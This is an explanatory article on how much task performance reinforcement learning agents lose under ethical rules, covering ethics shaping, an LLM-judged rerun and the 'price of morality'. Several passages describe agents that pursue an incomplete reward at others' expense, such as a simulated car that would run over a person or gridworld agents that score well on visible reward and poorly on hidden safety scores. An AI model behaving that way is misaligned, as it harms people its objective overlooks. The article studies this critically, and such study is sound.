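# The performance cost of ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

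## Rewards, policies and ethical rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events, such as points added for reaching a destination or deducted for a crash. Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically, and in recent years many of its researchers have studied reinforcement learning agents. Their work raises the question of how much of the reward for its job an agent gives up when it must also obey an ethical rule.

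Wu and Lin's *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) describes a simulated car trained to avoid collisions and keep its lane on a road with several lanes. In the next lane, an elderly person with dementia is wandering among the traffic. A decent driver would pull over and pick the person up. The car's sensors register the person, but it drives past because its reward contains no term for people. The numbers in this example are small enough to work through by hand.

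### The decision problem

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) lists the standard parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. For the car, the main parts are as follows.

- **States.** A state is the information on which the agent acts at one moment. In Wu and Lin's simulation five features record the car's lane. Twelve more record, in coarse steps, how far away the nearest other car and the nearest wounded cat are in the left, current and right lanes. (In the rescue version, elderly people take the place of the cats.)
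- **Actions.** The car has three: steer into the lane on the left, steer into the lane on the right, or go straight.
- **Transitions.** These are the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. If the car goes straight behind a slower one, the gap will probably shrink. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and earlier history makes no further difference.
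- **Reward.** The car loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for each step on which it drives straight.
- **Discount factor.** This is a number between 0 and 1, written γ, that sets how much later rewards count.

Real cars can rarely observe the whole state. For example, a lorry may hide a pedestrian. The problem is then a partially observable MDP, in which some of the state is hidden from the agent.

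A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. "If a slow car is close ahead and the left lane is clear, steer left" could be part of a driving policy. Some policies fix a single action for each situation, and others give each possible action a probability.

The *return* is the reward that the agent collects over one episode, which for the car is one drive. Ten steps straight ahead give a return of 5, or 4.5 if the car changes lane once during those steps. A collision cancels the reward from forty steps straight ahead.

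With discounting, the return becomes

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Suppose a collision lies five steps ahead. With γ at 0.9 it counts as about −11.8 now instead of −20. With γ at 0.5 it counts as about −0.6, hardly more than the half point for going straight at once, so the car has little reason to act early. A penalty for harming someone would shrink with distance in the same way.

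Discounting helps agents to learn, but it's often a poor way to score them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments from DeepMind, uses discounting to train agents but leaves it out of the environments themselves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. Nearly all the driving papers it examines discount future rewards as an aid to learning, but a drive has a beginning and an end, so its rewards should normally be added up without discounting.

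A *value function* gives the return that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G \mid \text{start in } s, \text{ follow } \pi\,]$$

A state with an open road ahead has a high value for the car, while a state with a slow car just ahead and traffic on both sides has a low value. The *action value*, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If the elderly person is in the left lane of an otherwise empty road, with ten steps to go and no discounting, going straight has a value of 5 and steering left to pick the person up has a value of 4.5.

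The agent doesn't know these values at the start, so it keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and improves the estimates as it drives. After each step it moves the latest estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for its next action. Wu and Lin use an algorithm called SARSA, which does this with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

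where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Say the estimate for steering left is 1, and the car steers left and crashes. With α at 0.1, γ at 0.9 and a next estimate of 1, the new estimate is 1 + 0.1 × (−20 + 0.9 − 1), or about −1. A few more crashes of that kind and the car will stop steering left in that state.

### What happens when the reward is incomplete

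The reward $r$ is the only part of that update that reflects what the designer wants. The car receives 0.5 for passing an elderly person, the same as for passing an empty stretch of road. Its distance features would let it tell the two situations apart, but because the rewards are equal, it never learns to treat them differently. Driving on earns 0.5 more than stopping to help, which is enough for the learned policy to drive on.

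The result is worse when the person stands in the car's own lane. Going straight still earns 0.5, because the collision penalty covers only other cars, and swerving earns nothing. A car that has learned to maximise this reward will therefore run the person over. Better training would not prevent this, because the car's policy is already the best one for the reward the designer wrote.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about everything else, so an agent may cause serious disruption for a tiny gain at its task. Their example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The robot is indifferent to the vase because its objective gives the vase a weight of zero. An agent with such an objective will still behave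 well when good conduct also increases its reward. For example, a car that loses points for hitting other cars also spares the people inside them. But the objective offers no such protection when good conduct would reduce the reward.

Amodei and colleagues argue that adding a penalty for breaking the vase isn't enough, because there are too many other things an agent could damage for anyone to list them all. Wu and Lin agree that listing every ethical case would take a lot of work, if it's possible at all. They add that the right action can change with the situation, so a handwritten rule may go out of date. Both objections are stronger for something like a household robot, which might meet almost anything, than for an agent in a simulation with one known rule, where the designer can at least write the penalty down and see what it does.

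Published driving rewards cover more than Wu and Lin's deliberately incomplete one, but they also have gaps. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is one fixed penalty for any collision, so a low-speed scrape is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers vary the penalty with the speed of the crash or with whom the car hits. Helping a stranger doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories.

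Nor does it follow that a concern is safe once the reward mentions it. Knox and colleagues compared two simple outcomes, a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine published reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of them gave the higher return to the crash. They then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function would favour leaving it parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, to which real safety standards hardly apply.)

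One defence of such lenient rewards is that an untrained car crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty may teach it that the best policy is to stay still. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a better policy or raising the collision penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves. That seems a fair answer for training, but the designer must still decide what the true value is.

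Designers have three main ways of putting a missing ethical concern back:

- They can add a *shaping reward*, such as a bonus for each rescue or a penalty for each person struck, and multiply it by an *ethical weight* to set its importance against the task.
- They can constrain the policy, so that the agent seeks the highest task return among policies that keep *violations*, the counted breaches of an ethical rule, within a limit.
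- They can give the ethical concern a separate objective with its own score, and choose between the two scores by a weighting or an order of priority.

Changing the reward is the most common approach. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), lists 22 papers that modify the reward function and eight that modify the policy. Sorted by type of algorithm, the same literature includes 13 papers with several objectives and only three under constrained or safe reinforcement learning. The same paper can appear in more than one category, because many designers who use several objectives still write the ethical one as a reward.

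### Task measures and ethical measures

Adding an ethical term to the reward makes the results harder to interpret. If the car in the ten-step drive gets a bonus of 5 for picking up the elderly person, the rescuing car collects 9.5 points and the car that drives past collects 5. The rescuing car scores higher even though it did slightly worse at driving. Its *task return*, which excludes the bonus, is 4.5, compared with 5 for the other car.

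For this reason, Knox and colleagues advise researchers to define the true reward and the shaping reward separately, and to report a return for each. But of the ten driving papers they studied most closely, eight clearly used shaping rewards, and none of those eight stated which parts of the reward were for shaping. Most of them also evaluated their trained cars with measures other than return. If such a car crashes often, readers can't easily tell whether it failed to learn to maximize its reward or the reward itself was bad.

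It helps, then, to separate task measures from ethical measures. *Task measures* record how well the agent does its job, including the task return, the time it takes, and whether it succeeds, for instance by reaching its goal. *Ethical measures* count violations, such as animals hit or people left in the road, and good deeds such as rescues. An event counts as a task measure if the task reward covers it, regardless of how grave it is. In Wu and Lin's simulation, a crash with another car is a task measure, even though it may kill someone, because the task reward covers avoiding crashes. Hitting a wounded cat is an ethical measure because the task reward omits it.

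Leike and colleagues instead combine both concerns in one hidden score. In one of their environments, the agent must reach a goal on a small grid with a box in its way. Its reward is 50 points for reaching the goal and −1 for every step. The hidden score, which they call the performance function, is the same reward minus 5 if the agent leaves the box against a wall, or minus 10 if it leaves it in a corner, because nobody can then push the box back. The two learning agents they tested became quite good at collecting the visible reward in such environments but did badly on the hidden scores.

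Leike and colleagues concede that this could be called unfair, since the agents had no access to the standard the experimenters judged them by. But they argue that real designers will also often have wishes that they did not manage to write into the reward. They also think it is possible to find algorithms that do the right thing even when the initial reward is wrong.

Another drawback of a single score is that it doesn't show whether an agent lost points by being slow or by doing damage. This matters more for measuring how much performance an agent loses by behaving ethically. An agent that stands still for the full 100 steps of an episode scores −100 and harms nothing. An agent that shoves the box into a corner and reaches the goal in ten steps scores 50 − 10 − 10, or 30. Leike and colleagues intend that ordering, and it is defensible if the job is worth doing.

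With task return and ethical conduct tallied separately, the car that drives past the elderly person has a task return of 5 and one violation, and the car that stops has a task return of 4.5 and one rescue. The half-point difference is the *performance loss*, the task return of an agent trained without the ethical rule minus that of an agent trained with it. Half a point is a fortieth of the penalty for a collision on Wu and Lin's scale, so a 2.5% risk of a crash during the lane change would double the expected loss.

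## The driving and rescue experiments of Wu and Lin

For a car that drives perfectly on an empty road, the half-point loss follows from the reward function alone. A car that has to learn among other traffic might lose more, or nothing. Wu and Lin tested this in three small simulations. In each, they trained one agent on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus a shaping reward for ethical conduct, and compared the two.

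Their method, ethics shaping, lets the agent learn ethical rules from records of human behaviour so that designers do not have to list them. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. In their example, the designer of a shopping robot writes a reward for finding the items and checking out, and the robot learns to help a lost child from records of ordinary people.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a better-known way to learn from people, infers a reward function from demonstrations of the job itself. Wu and Lin object that such demonstrations are expensive, so they are likely to come from a few people, who may not do the job well. Ethics shaping can use records of people with any purpose or none, such as walkers in a shopping district. But it has a narrower scope, covering only ethical conduct that doesn't depend on the goal, such as helping the injured or not running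 over animals. It doesn't cover, for example, an ambulance driver who passes one casualty to reach another.

### From human records to a shaping reward

The raw material is a list of pairs, each made up of a state and the action that a person took in it. Wu and Lin treat each pair as a vote that this was the best action in that state. They turn the votes into a human policy with a formula from earlier work on human feedback:

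$$\Pr\nolimits_H(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

Here $\Delta_{s,a}$ is the number of votes for action $a$ in state $s$ minus the number against, and $C$ is the confidence that a vote is right, which they set to 0.95. Human records contain only votes in favour, so they shift the counts in each state to have an average of zero. The sum in the second exponent then equals $-\Delta_{s,a}$, and the formula reduces to

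$$\Pr\nolimits_H(a \mid s) \propto \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{n_{s,a}} = 19^{\,n_{s,a}}$$

where $n_{s,a}$ is the number of times people took action $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose an elderly person stands one lane to the left and the road is otherwise clear. If the records contain a single driver in that state, who steered left, the human policy gives steering left a probability of about 90% and each of the other two actions 5%. A second driver who does the same raises steering left to 99.4% and lowers the others to 0.3% each. Because the formula depends on the difference between the counts, it turns narrow majorities into near certainties. If 51 drivers steered left and 49 went straight, steering left gets 99.7%. This does little harm with rules that almost everyone follows, but it would badly misrepresent people's views on a question that divides them.

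The next step is to express the agent's own preferences as probabilities. For this Wu and Lin use the Boltzmann distribution, which gives more probability to actions with higher estimated values:

$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the best action dominates. They then compare the two policies with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

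$$D = \sum_a \Pr\nolimits_Q(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\Pr_Q(a \mid s)}{\Pr_H(a \mid s)}$$

It is zero when agent and humans have the same probabilities, and large when the agent favours something that people almost never do.

Most differences between an agent and a human have nothing to do with ethics, so two thresholds decide when the divergence counts. After each action the agent receives:

- a penalty of $c_n D$ if it was more likely than people to take that action, and people take it with a probability below $\tau_n$, which should be close to zero;
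- a bonus of $c_p D$ if it was less likely than people to take that action, and people take it with a probability above $\tau_p$, which should be high;
- nothing in all other cases.

The constants $c_n$ and $c_p$ are the ethical weights. Suppose both are 1, the thresholds are 5% and 90%, and the records contain the two drivers who steered left. If the car has so far learned to go straight with a probability of 80%, and to steer left or right with a probability of 10% each, its divergence is about 4.7. Going straight now earns it 0.5 − 4.7, or −4.2, while steering left earns 4.7, so it will soon learn to steer left more often.

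The shaping reward shrinks as the car learns to steer left. Once the car steers left 90% of the time and takes each of the other actions 5% of the time, the divergence is only 0.2. Steering left then earns 0.2, while going straight earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so going straight earns more again. The designer needs weights large enough to keep the car steering left when the divergence is small.

The size of the penalty also depends on the number of records. With one recorded driver instead of two, the same car would have a divergence of 2.1 instead of 4.7, although ignoring the elderly person would be just as bad. In a state that appears nowhere in the records, each of the three actions has a probability of one third, which falls between the thresholds, so the car gets no guidance.

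Another difficulty is that rare actions aren't always wrong. In the example, steering right brings the same penalty as driving on, only because neither driver steered right. Wu and Lin want the records to come from people with many different goals, so that habits specific to one goal have little influence. That should help, but people with all sorts of goals also avoid walking into walls, for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Penalising such actions by mistake could reduce the agent's task return with no ethical gain.

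Wu and Lin also argue that learning from records of human behaviour can accommodate changing norms. If the designer keeps only the latest observations for each state, the human policy learned from them will change as the norms do. Once people no longer follow a norm, the agent is no longer penalised for breaking it.

### Grab a Milk and the idea of slack

In the first task, Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk. The room is a 10 by 10 grid with the robot in one corner, the milk in the opposite corner and 16 babies, five of them crying. The robot moves one cell at a time in any of four directions. Entering a baby's cell comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The task reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step, regardless of what happens to the babies.

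The shortest route takes 18 steps, nine along each side of the grid. The steps can come in any order, so there are 48,620 equally short routes, each with a return of 20 − 17 = 3. An agent trained on the task reward has no reason to prefer any one of them. If one of these routes avoids the quiet babies and passes the crying ones, the robot can take it without lowering its return.

A task has *slack* for an ethical rule when at least one of the policies with the highest task return also obeys the rule. The performance loss can then be zero, because the rule only narrows the choice among policies with equal task return. Slack depends on the rule as well as the task. In the milk room, avoiding the quiet babies requires only that one of the thousands of shortest routes be clear of them. Visiting all five crying babies is harder, because a robot on a shortest route never steps back. If one crying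 baby is off to the side, the robot needs at least two extra steps to reach it, one out of its way and one to make up for it, and its return falls from 3 to 1.

Wu and Lin generated their human data for this task with random walks. At each baby, the simulated person followed the ethical rule (go to crying babies, avoid quiet ones) with a probability of 0.95. The agent with ethics shaping crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than the ordinary agent, and the additional duties didn't significantly affect how fast it learned its route. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did. They reacted only to babies in neighbouring cells, whereas reinforcement learning carries the value of a later bonus back to earlier steps, so the agent could take babies further along into account when choosing its route.

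### Avoiding cats

Driving and Avoiding uses the car from the previous section, with the same actions, features and task reward. The car is faster than everything else on the road. Some lanes contain badly wounded cats, which represent any injured creature or person. The car approaches them faster than it approaches anything else because they can't move.

Here too, the car can sometimes avoid a cat with almost no loss of task return. When a slower car blocks the lane and both neighbouring lanes are free of traffic, steering left and steering right have much the same return, so the car can steer right if there is a cat in the left lane. But when the cat is in the car's own lane on an open road, avoiding it forfeits the half point for going straight. Sometimes there is a cat in one lane and traffic in the others. In that case, the simulated drivers who supplied the human data always put sparing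 the cats first and changing lanes to avoid collisions second. That ordering could have greatly reduced the return, since a collision loses as many points as forty lane changes.

Over 150 runs, Wu and Lin found that the car with ethics shaping hit significantly fewer cats than the car without it. They found no significant difference between the two in cumulative reward or collisions, though this doesn't establish that they performed equally well. Cats and cars are both obstacles, so a car that has learned to steer around one has already learned most of what it needs to avoid the other.

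The shaped car also hit fewer cats while it was still learning, because the penalties apply during training. Wu and Lin count this as progress on dangerous exploration, the harm an agent does while trying things out. The number of cats hit during training makes no difference in a simulator, but it would matter a good deal for a machine that learned on real roads.

### Rescuing people

In Driving and Rescuing, the car should pick up elderly people instead of avoiding cats. As a simplification, the car rescues a person instantly by driving through their position, a movement that counted as a violation in the cat task. This changes how much ethical behaviour affects driving performance, because the car must be in a person's lane to rescue them but can avoid a cat by being in any other lane.

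The shaped car rescued significantly more people than the ordinary car, with little difference in collisions, but its cumulative reward was slightly lower. Wu and Lin call the lower reward reasonable, because a car has to make the sacrifice of switching lanes to rescue anyone.

Their reward function makes it possible to check how far this explanation goes. If the shaped car makes $m$ more lane changes per drive than the ordinary car and has $k$ more collisions, then

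$$\text{performance loss} = 0.5\,m + 20\,k$$

A lane change loses the car half a point, as much as a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the probability of a collision. A loss of 2 points per drive could therefore come from four additional lane changes, which seems a very small sacrifice for up to four rescues. It could equally come from one additional crash in every ten drives, which few people would consider small. Lane changes could explain nearly all of the loss only if the two cars' collision counts were within a few hundredths of a crash per drive of each other. "Not much difference" in collisions makes the lane-change explanation more likely, but a difference of a tenth of a crash per drive is easy to overlook on a learning curve.

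Even if lane changes explain the loss, whether the loss is reasonable depends on the value of a rescue, which the task reward sets at zero. A car that leaves its lane to rescue people it would otherwise have passed will almost certainly score lower, so we should expect a slightly lower return from a car that has learned to rescue people. But the return would also fall if the car had simply become worse at driving.

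### How much the results can bear

Wu and Lin measure performance as cumulative reward over one episode but don't specify whether the shaped car's total includes its shaping reward. This could matter in the rescue task. If the total includes bonuses for heading towards people, the task reward was lower than the curve suggests, and the true performance loss was more than slight. The curve probably shows the task reward alone. Wu and Lin attribute the dip to lane switching, which lowers the task reward, so their explanation fits this reading most naturally. This reading also makes the comparison with the ordinary car fair.

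Wu and Lin present their results mainly as learning curves, with error bars of one standard error, and give few figures in the text. This makes it hard to say how many points the shaped car lost for each person it rescued, which would be the most useful figure. For both kinds of agent, they also report the best performance found while varying the learning rate, the discount factor and, for the shaped agent, the two ethical weights. The shaped agent had more settings to tune, which may have made its results look better. We also can't tell from the best run how a car would perform if its designer got the weights wrong.

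A more basic limitation is that the human data were simulated. Wu and Lin proposed ethics shaping so that designers wouldn't have to write ethical rules, but in all three tasks they wrote the rules themselves and used them to generate the behaviour the agents learned from. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of shaping. The experiments show that an agent can recover a rule from behaviour that mostly follows it, with little loss of task performance, but they don't show that records of real drivers contain the rule in usable form. Those records would be sparsest for the states that matter most, because few drivers ever meet a confused pedestrian in the fast lane.

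### The same tasks with a language model as the judge

Large language models offer another way around the shortage of human data, since they can judge an action in a situation that nobody has recorded. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) rebuilt the milk and rescue tasks to test this with their system, AMULED. The figures below come from the later journal version, *AMULED* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2026), which gives average counts for each agent. The study isn't a strict replication, because the researchers changed the learning algorithm, the shaping method and the details of the tasks.

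AMULED trains in two stages. A base agent first learns the job from the task reward alone. A copy of it then continues training with a different reward, in which the original task reward no longer appears:

$$r = f(B, a) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{feedback}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the language model's approval of action $a$, based on a table of beliefs $B$. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, for departing from the base agent's policy. Wu and Lin used the divergence to bring their agent's behaviour closer to that of humans, whereas here it keeps the agent close to the driving or route-finding it has already learned.

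To obtain the beliefs, Dubey and colleagues describe the current state in words to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and ask it for a probability for each action from five moral points of view: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties), virtue, care and social justice. They combine the five answers using a method from sensor engineering. It gives less weight to a view that differs from the others, adjusts for each view's uncertainty, takes the weighted average and then combines that average with itself four times. When every belief refers to a single action, this is equivalent to raising each averaged probability to the fifth power and rescaling. An average of 50%, 30% and 20% becomes about 92%, 7% and 1%, so a moderate preference becomes a near certainty, as in ethics shaping.

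The new milk room has 8 by 8 cells, with five crying babies and six sleeping ones, and the shortest route takes 14 steps. On average, the base agent took 14.0 steps and passed 4.0 crying and 3.8 sleeping babies. Dubey and colleagues also trained an agent with a simple handwritten shaping reward of +1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one. This agent visited all five crying babies, disturbed none of the sleeping ones and still took 14.0 steps, so perfect conduct evidently doesn't require a longer route in this room.

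AMULED came close, with 14.2 steps, 4.9 crying babies and 0.6 sleeping ones. Its route was 0.2 steps (1.4%) longer than the base agent's, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The abstract of the journal version instead reports a 5.1% increase in path length. In the detailed results, that figure is how much *shorter* AMULED's routes were than those of a third agent, which learned from simulated human feedback and took 14.9 steps. The other percentages in the abstract are also relative to that agent, so they don't measure how ethical training changed performance relative to the base agent.

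Even when an ethical route requires no extra steps, an agent may not find it. When Dubey and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the robot needed 20.0 steps, six more than necessary, and still passed 0.8 sleeping babies. GPT-4o-mini also sometimes identified a sleeping baby on the right and described disturbing it as wrong, but still recommended going right to get closer to the milk, although going up would have brought the robot just as close. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better. The handwritten reward achieved perfect conduct in 14 steps, so the extra steps resulted from poor advice, not the ethical rule.

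The rescue task has five lanes and lasts 300 steps. The table gives the average counts per drive. Its last two columns convert these counts to points using Wu and Lin's task reward, so that they can be compared with the earlier experiment. For the base agent, 283.8 steps without a lane change add 141.9 points and one collision subtracts 20, which leaves about 122. The agents were trained on different rewards.

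| Agent | Collisions | Lane changes | People rescued | Task return | Points lost per extra rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 | 122 | – |
| AMULED | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 | 83 | 5 |
| Simulated human feedback | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 | 42 | 21 |
| Handwritten bonus | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 | −184 | 23 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that AMULED improves ethical behaviour without substantially degrading task performance. It does very well compared with the other two ethically trained agents. It more than doubled the base agent's rescues, but it also doubled the collisions and more than tripled the lane changes, both statistically significant increases. Its task return, measured by Wu and Lin's reward, was about a third lower than the base agent's. Rescuing 7.7 more people per drive may well justify this decline in performance, but the decline is hard to call insubstantial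 when avoiding collisions is the primary goal.

The handwritten bonus did worst on the task. It gave 400 points for each rescue and 20 for each step in the same lane, but the car trained with it changed lanes in more than half of its steps and crashed 12.5 times per drive. Dubey and colleagues take this as a sign that such rewards are hard to balance by hand. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because they tried a range of values for AMULED's λ and found that 2.5 gave the best trade-off, but report the handwritten bonus at only one setting. With a smaller bonus, the car might have rescued fewer people but crashed far less often.

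The rerun also gives some reason to doubt that lane changes explain the loss. AMULED made 38 more lane changes than the base agent and 7.7 more rescues, which is about five additional lane changes per additional rescue. Most of these lane changes were probably unnecessary, because the version with Llama 3.1 as the judge rescued 12.2 people with only 23.0 lane changes. That is about one additional lane change per additional rescue, as in the half-point example. But this version also had 2.0 collisions per drive, twice as many as the base agent. Of the 23 points it lost on Wu and Lin's reward, the additional collision accounts for 20 and the lane changes for little more than 3.

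## How to measure what ethical behaviour costs

Any car has to give up some points to rescue people, and a badly trained car gives up more. The last car's 23-point loss could come from the rescues or from poor training. To separate the two, we need the best score any car could reach while obeying the rule and the best score it could reach without the rule. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein define the performance lost to an ethical rule as the gap between these two scores, which they call the *price of morality*.

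### The best policy with the rule and without it

The definition belongs to a design that they call an ethically compliant autonomous system. A decision-making model describes the task and contains nothing about ethics. An ethical context holds the information that the rule needs, such as a list of forbidden states. A moral principle, written ρ, classes each whole policy as moral or immoral. The system then looks for the policy with the highest value among the moral ones:

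$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi)$$

Write $\pi^*_\rho$ for the solution and $\pi^*$ for the best policy when nothing is off limits. The price of morality is the largest difference between their values in any state:

$$\psi = \max_{s}\,\bigl|\,V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s)\,\bigr|$$

In a version of the ten-step drive from the first section, there is at most one person on the road, and a rule requires the car to pick up anyone in the next lane. On an empty road, the policy that follows the rule and the policy that ignores it both have a value of 5. With a person in the next lane, following the rule has a value of 4.5 and ignoring it has a value of 5. The largest drop in value from any state is therefore half a point, however rarely the car meets anyone. If the task leaves enough slack to follow the rule in every state, the drop is zero.

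*An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, introduced the idea a year earlier and tested it on a simulated library robot. The robot had to cross the room without being too loud or coming too close to anyone, so it took a longer path than it otherwise would have. The resulting performance loss was 12.7, or 15.2%.

None of this involves learning. Svegliato and colleagues assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities, and they compute both policies by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under constraints. The unknowns are the numbers $\mu(s,a)$, the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program chooses them to maximise

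$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to $\mu(s,a) \geq 0$ and, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_{a'}\mu(s',a') = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward, $d(s')$ the probability of starting in $s'$, and $T(s,a,s')$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The equation ensures that the car acts in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there.

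An ethical rule adds a constraint on the values $\mu(s,a)$. To keep the car out of a forbidden state $f$, the designer requires $T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a) = 0$ for every state and action, so the policy never takes an action that could lead to $f$. The solver finds the exact optimum with and without this constraint, so the measured loss in performance includes no learning error.

### Prices in a simulated city

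Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a car that drives between places such as a home, a school and an office. The speed limit is 25 mph on city streets, 45 mph on county roads and 75 mph on highways. Each new road has a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic and otherwise has light traffic. The car then chooses to drive 10 mph below the limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. Turning onto a road takes five seconds, and each 10 mph of acceleration takes two seconds. The reward measures only time, and the model contains no collisions, so only the ethical rules account for danger to pedestrians.

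They wrote rules based on three moral theories, and stress that these are simplifications:

- Under divine command theory, an act is wrong if a divine authority forbids it. The car must stay out of hazardous states, which means never exceeding the limit. A stricter version also forbids inconsiderate states, in which the car drives at the limit among heavy pedestrian traffic.
- The theory of prima facie duties recognises several duties that can conflict. The car neglects smooth operation if it drives below the limit in light traffic. It neglects careful operation if it speeds, or drives at the limit in heavy traffic. Each neglect brings a penalty, higher for careless driving, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance.
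- In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do. The car may only copy moral exemplars. Cautious ones drive at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. Proactive ones avoid highways and a set of populated places that includes the school and the college.

The table shows how much value the agent loses by behaving ethically on three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the best unrestricted policy. Because the reward is based on time, a 20% loss means roughly 20% more time on the road.

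| Rule | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: no hazardous states | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command: no hazardous or inconsiderate states | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue: cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue: cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

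The stricter divine command rule and the cautious virtue rule reduce performance by the same amount on every journey, because the fastest policy permitted under either is to drive at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. A car with duties and a tolerance of zero would have to drive the same way. The performance loss depends on which policies a rule permits, and the best permitted policy can be the same under three quite different moral theories.

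Simple arithmetic explains the size of the speeding figures. A mile of city street takes 103 seconds at 35 mph and 144 seconds at 25 mph, so obeying the limit adds 40% to the time. A mile of highway takes 42 seconds at 85 mph and 48 seconds at 75 mph, so obeying the limit there adds about 13%. On a county road it adds 22%. The performance losses from forbidding hazardous states, 14.55% to 20.12%, are towards the lower end of this range, as expected if the car covers much of its journey on faster roads. According to Tscharaktschiew (2016), in *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior*, many drivers overestimate the time that speeding saves, so a passenger's impression of how much time a law-abiding car loses is no substitute for calculating it.

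Tolerance reduces the time that ethical behaviour adds to a journey, because the car can use its permitted neglect where that saves time. On the journey that Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, the car with a tolerance of 9 sometimes speeds on the first road when pedestrian traffic is light, and drives there at the limit when it is heavy. On the remaining roads it behaves like the cautious car. With this tolerance, the car is faster on all three journeys than one that never speeds, so it loses little time partly because it sometimes speeds.

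Adding the proactive rule nearly doubles the performance loss on the first journey, from 21.13% to 40.89%. On the second, the loss more than quadruples, and the drive takes almost twice as long as the speeding car's. On the third, the loss rises by just over two percentage points. A speed rule slows the car by a limited factor on each road, but a rule against certain roads and places can force it to take a detour, whose length depends on the map. In the illustrated journey, the unrestricted car takes three roads, ending with a highway, while the proactive car takes five and passes a pizza place, a grocery store and the town hall. The unrestricted route passes neither the school nor the college, so the ban on highways probably lengthened this journey more than avoiding crowded places did.

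### The largest difference or the average

In a follow-up, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein explain why they use the largest difference across all states instead of the mean, median or sum. An average can hide a few states in which the rule causes a large loss, so the maximum is the conservative choice. It is useful to a designer who wants to know how badly a rule could affect the task, but less useful to someone running a thousand cars, who will mostly care about the average loss per drive. If one drive in a hundred involves a rescue that loses half a point, and the others lose nothing, the largest loss is 0.5 and the average is 0.005.

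The maximum loss can also fail to reflect real improvements. Nashed and colleagues simulated two lanes of traffic merging into one at roadworks, where a car with the right of way can let another in or carry on. Each car loses a point for every step until it has merged, so without an ethical rule the car always carries on. One of their rules, modelled on act utilitarianism, requires the car to choose an action whose total value for all the cars is within a set tolerance of the highest possible. With a tolerance below 1.8 the car always lets others in, from 1.8 to 3.8 its choice depends on the state, and from 3.8 it always carries on. As the tolerance rose, the car's performance sometimes improved while the maximum loss stayed the same, because the improvement was not in the state with the largest loss.

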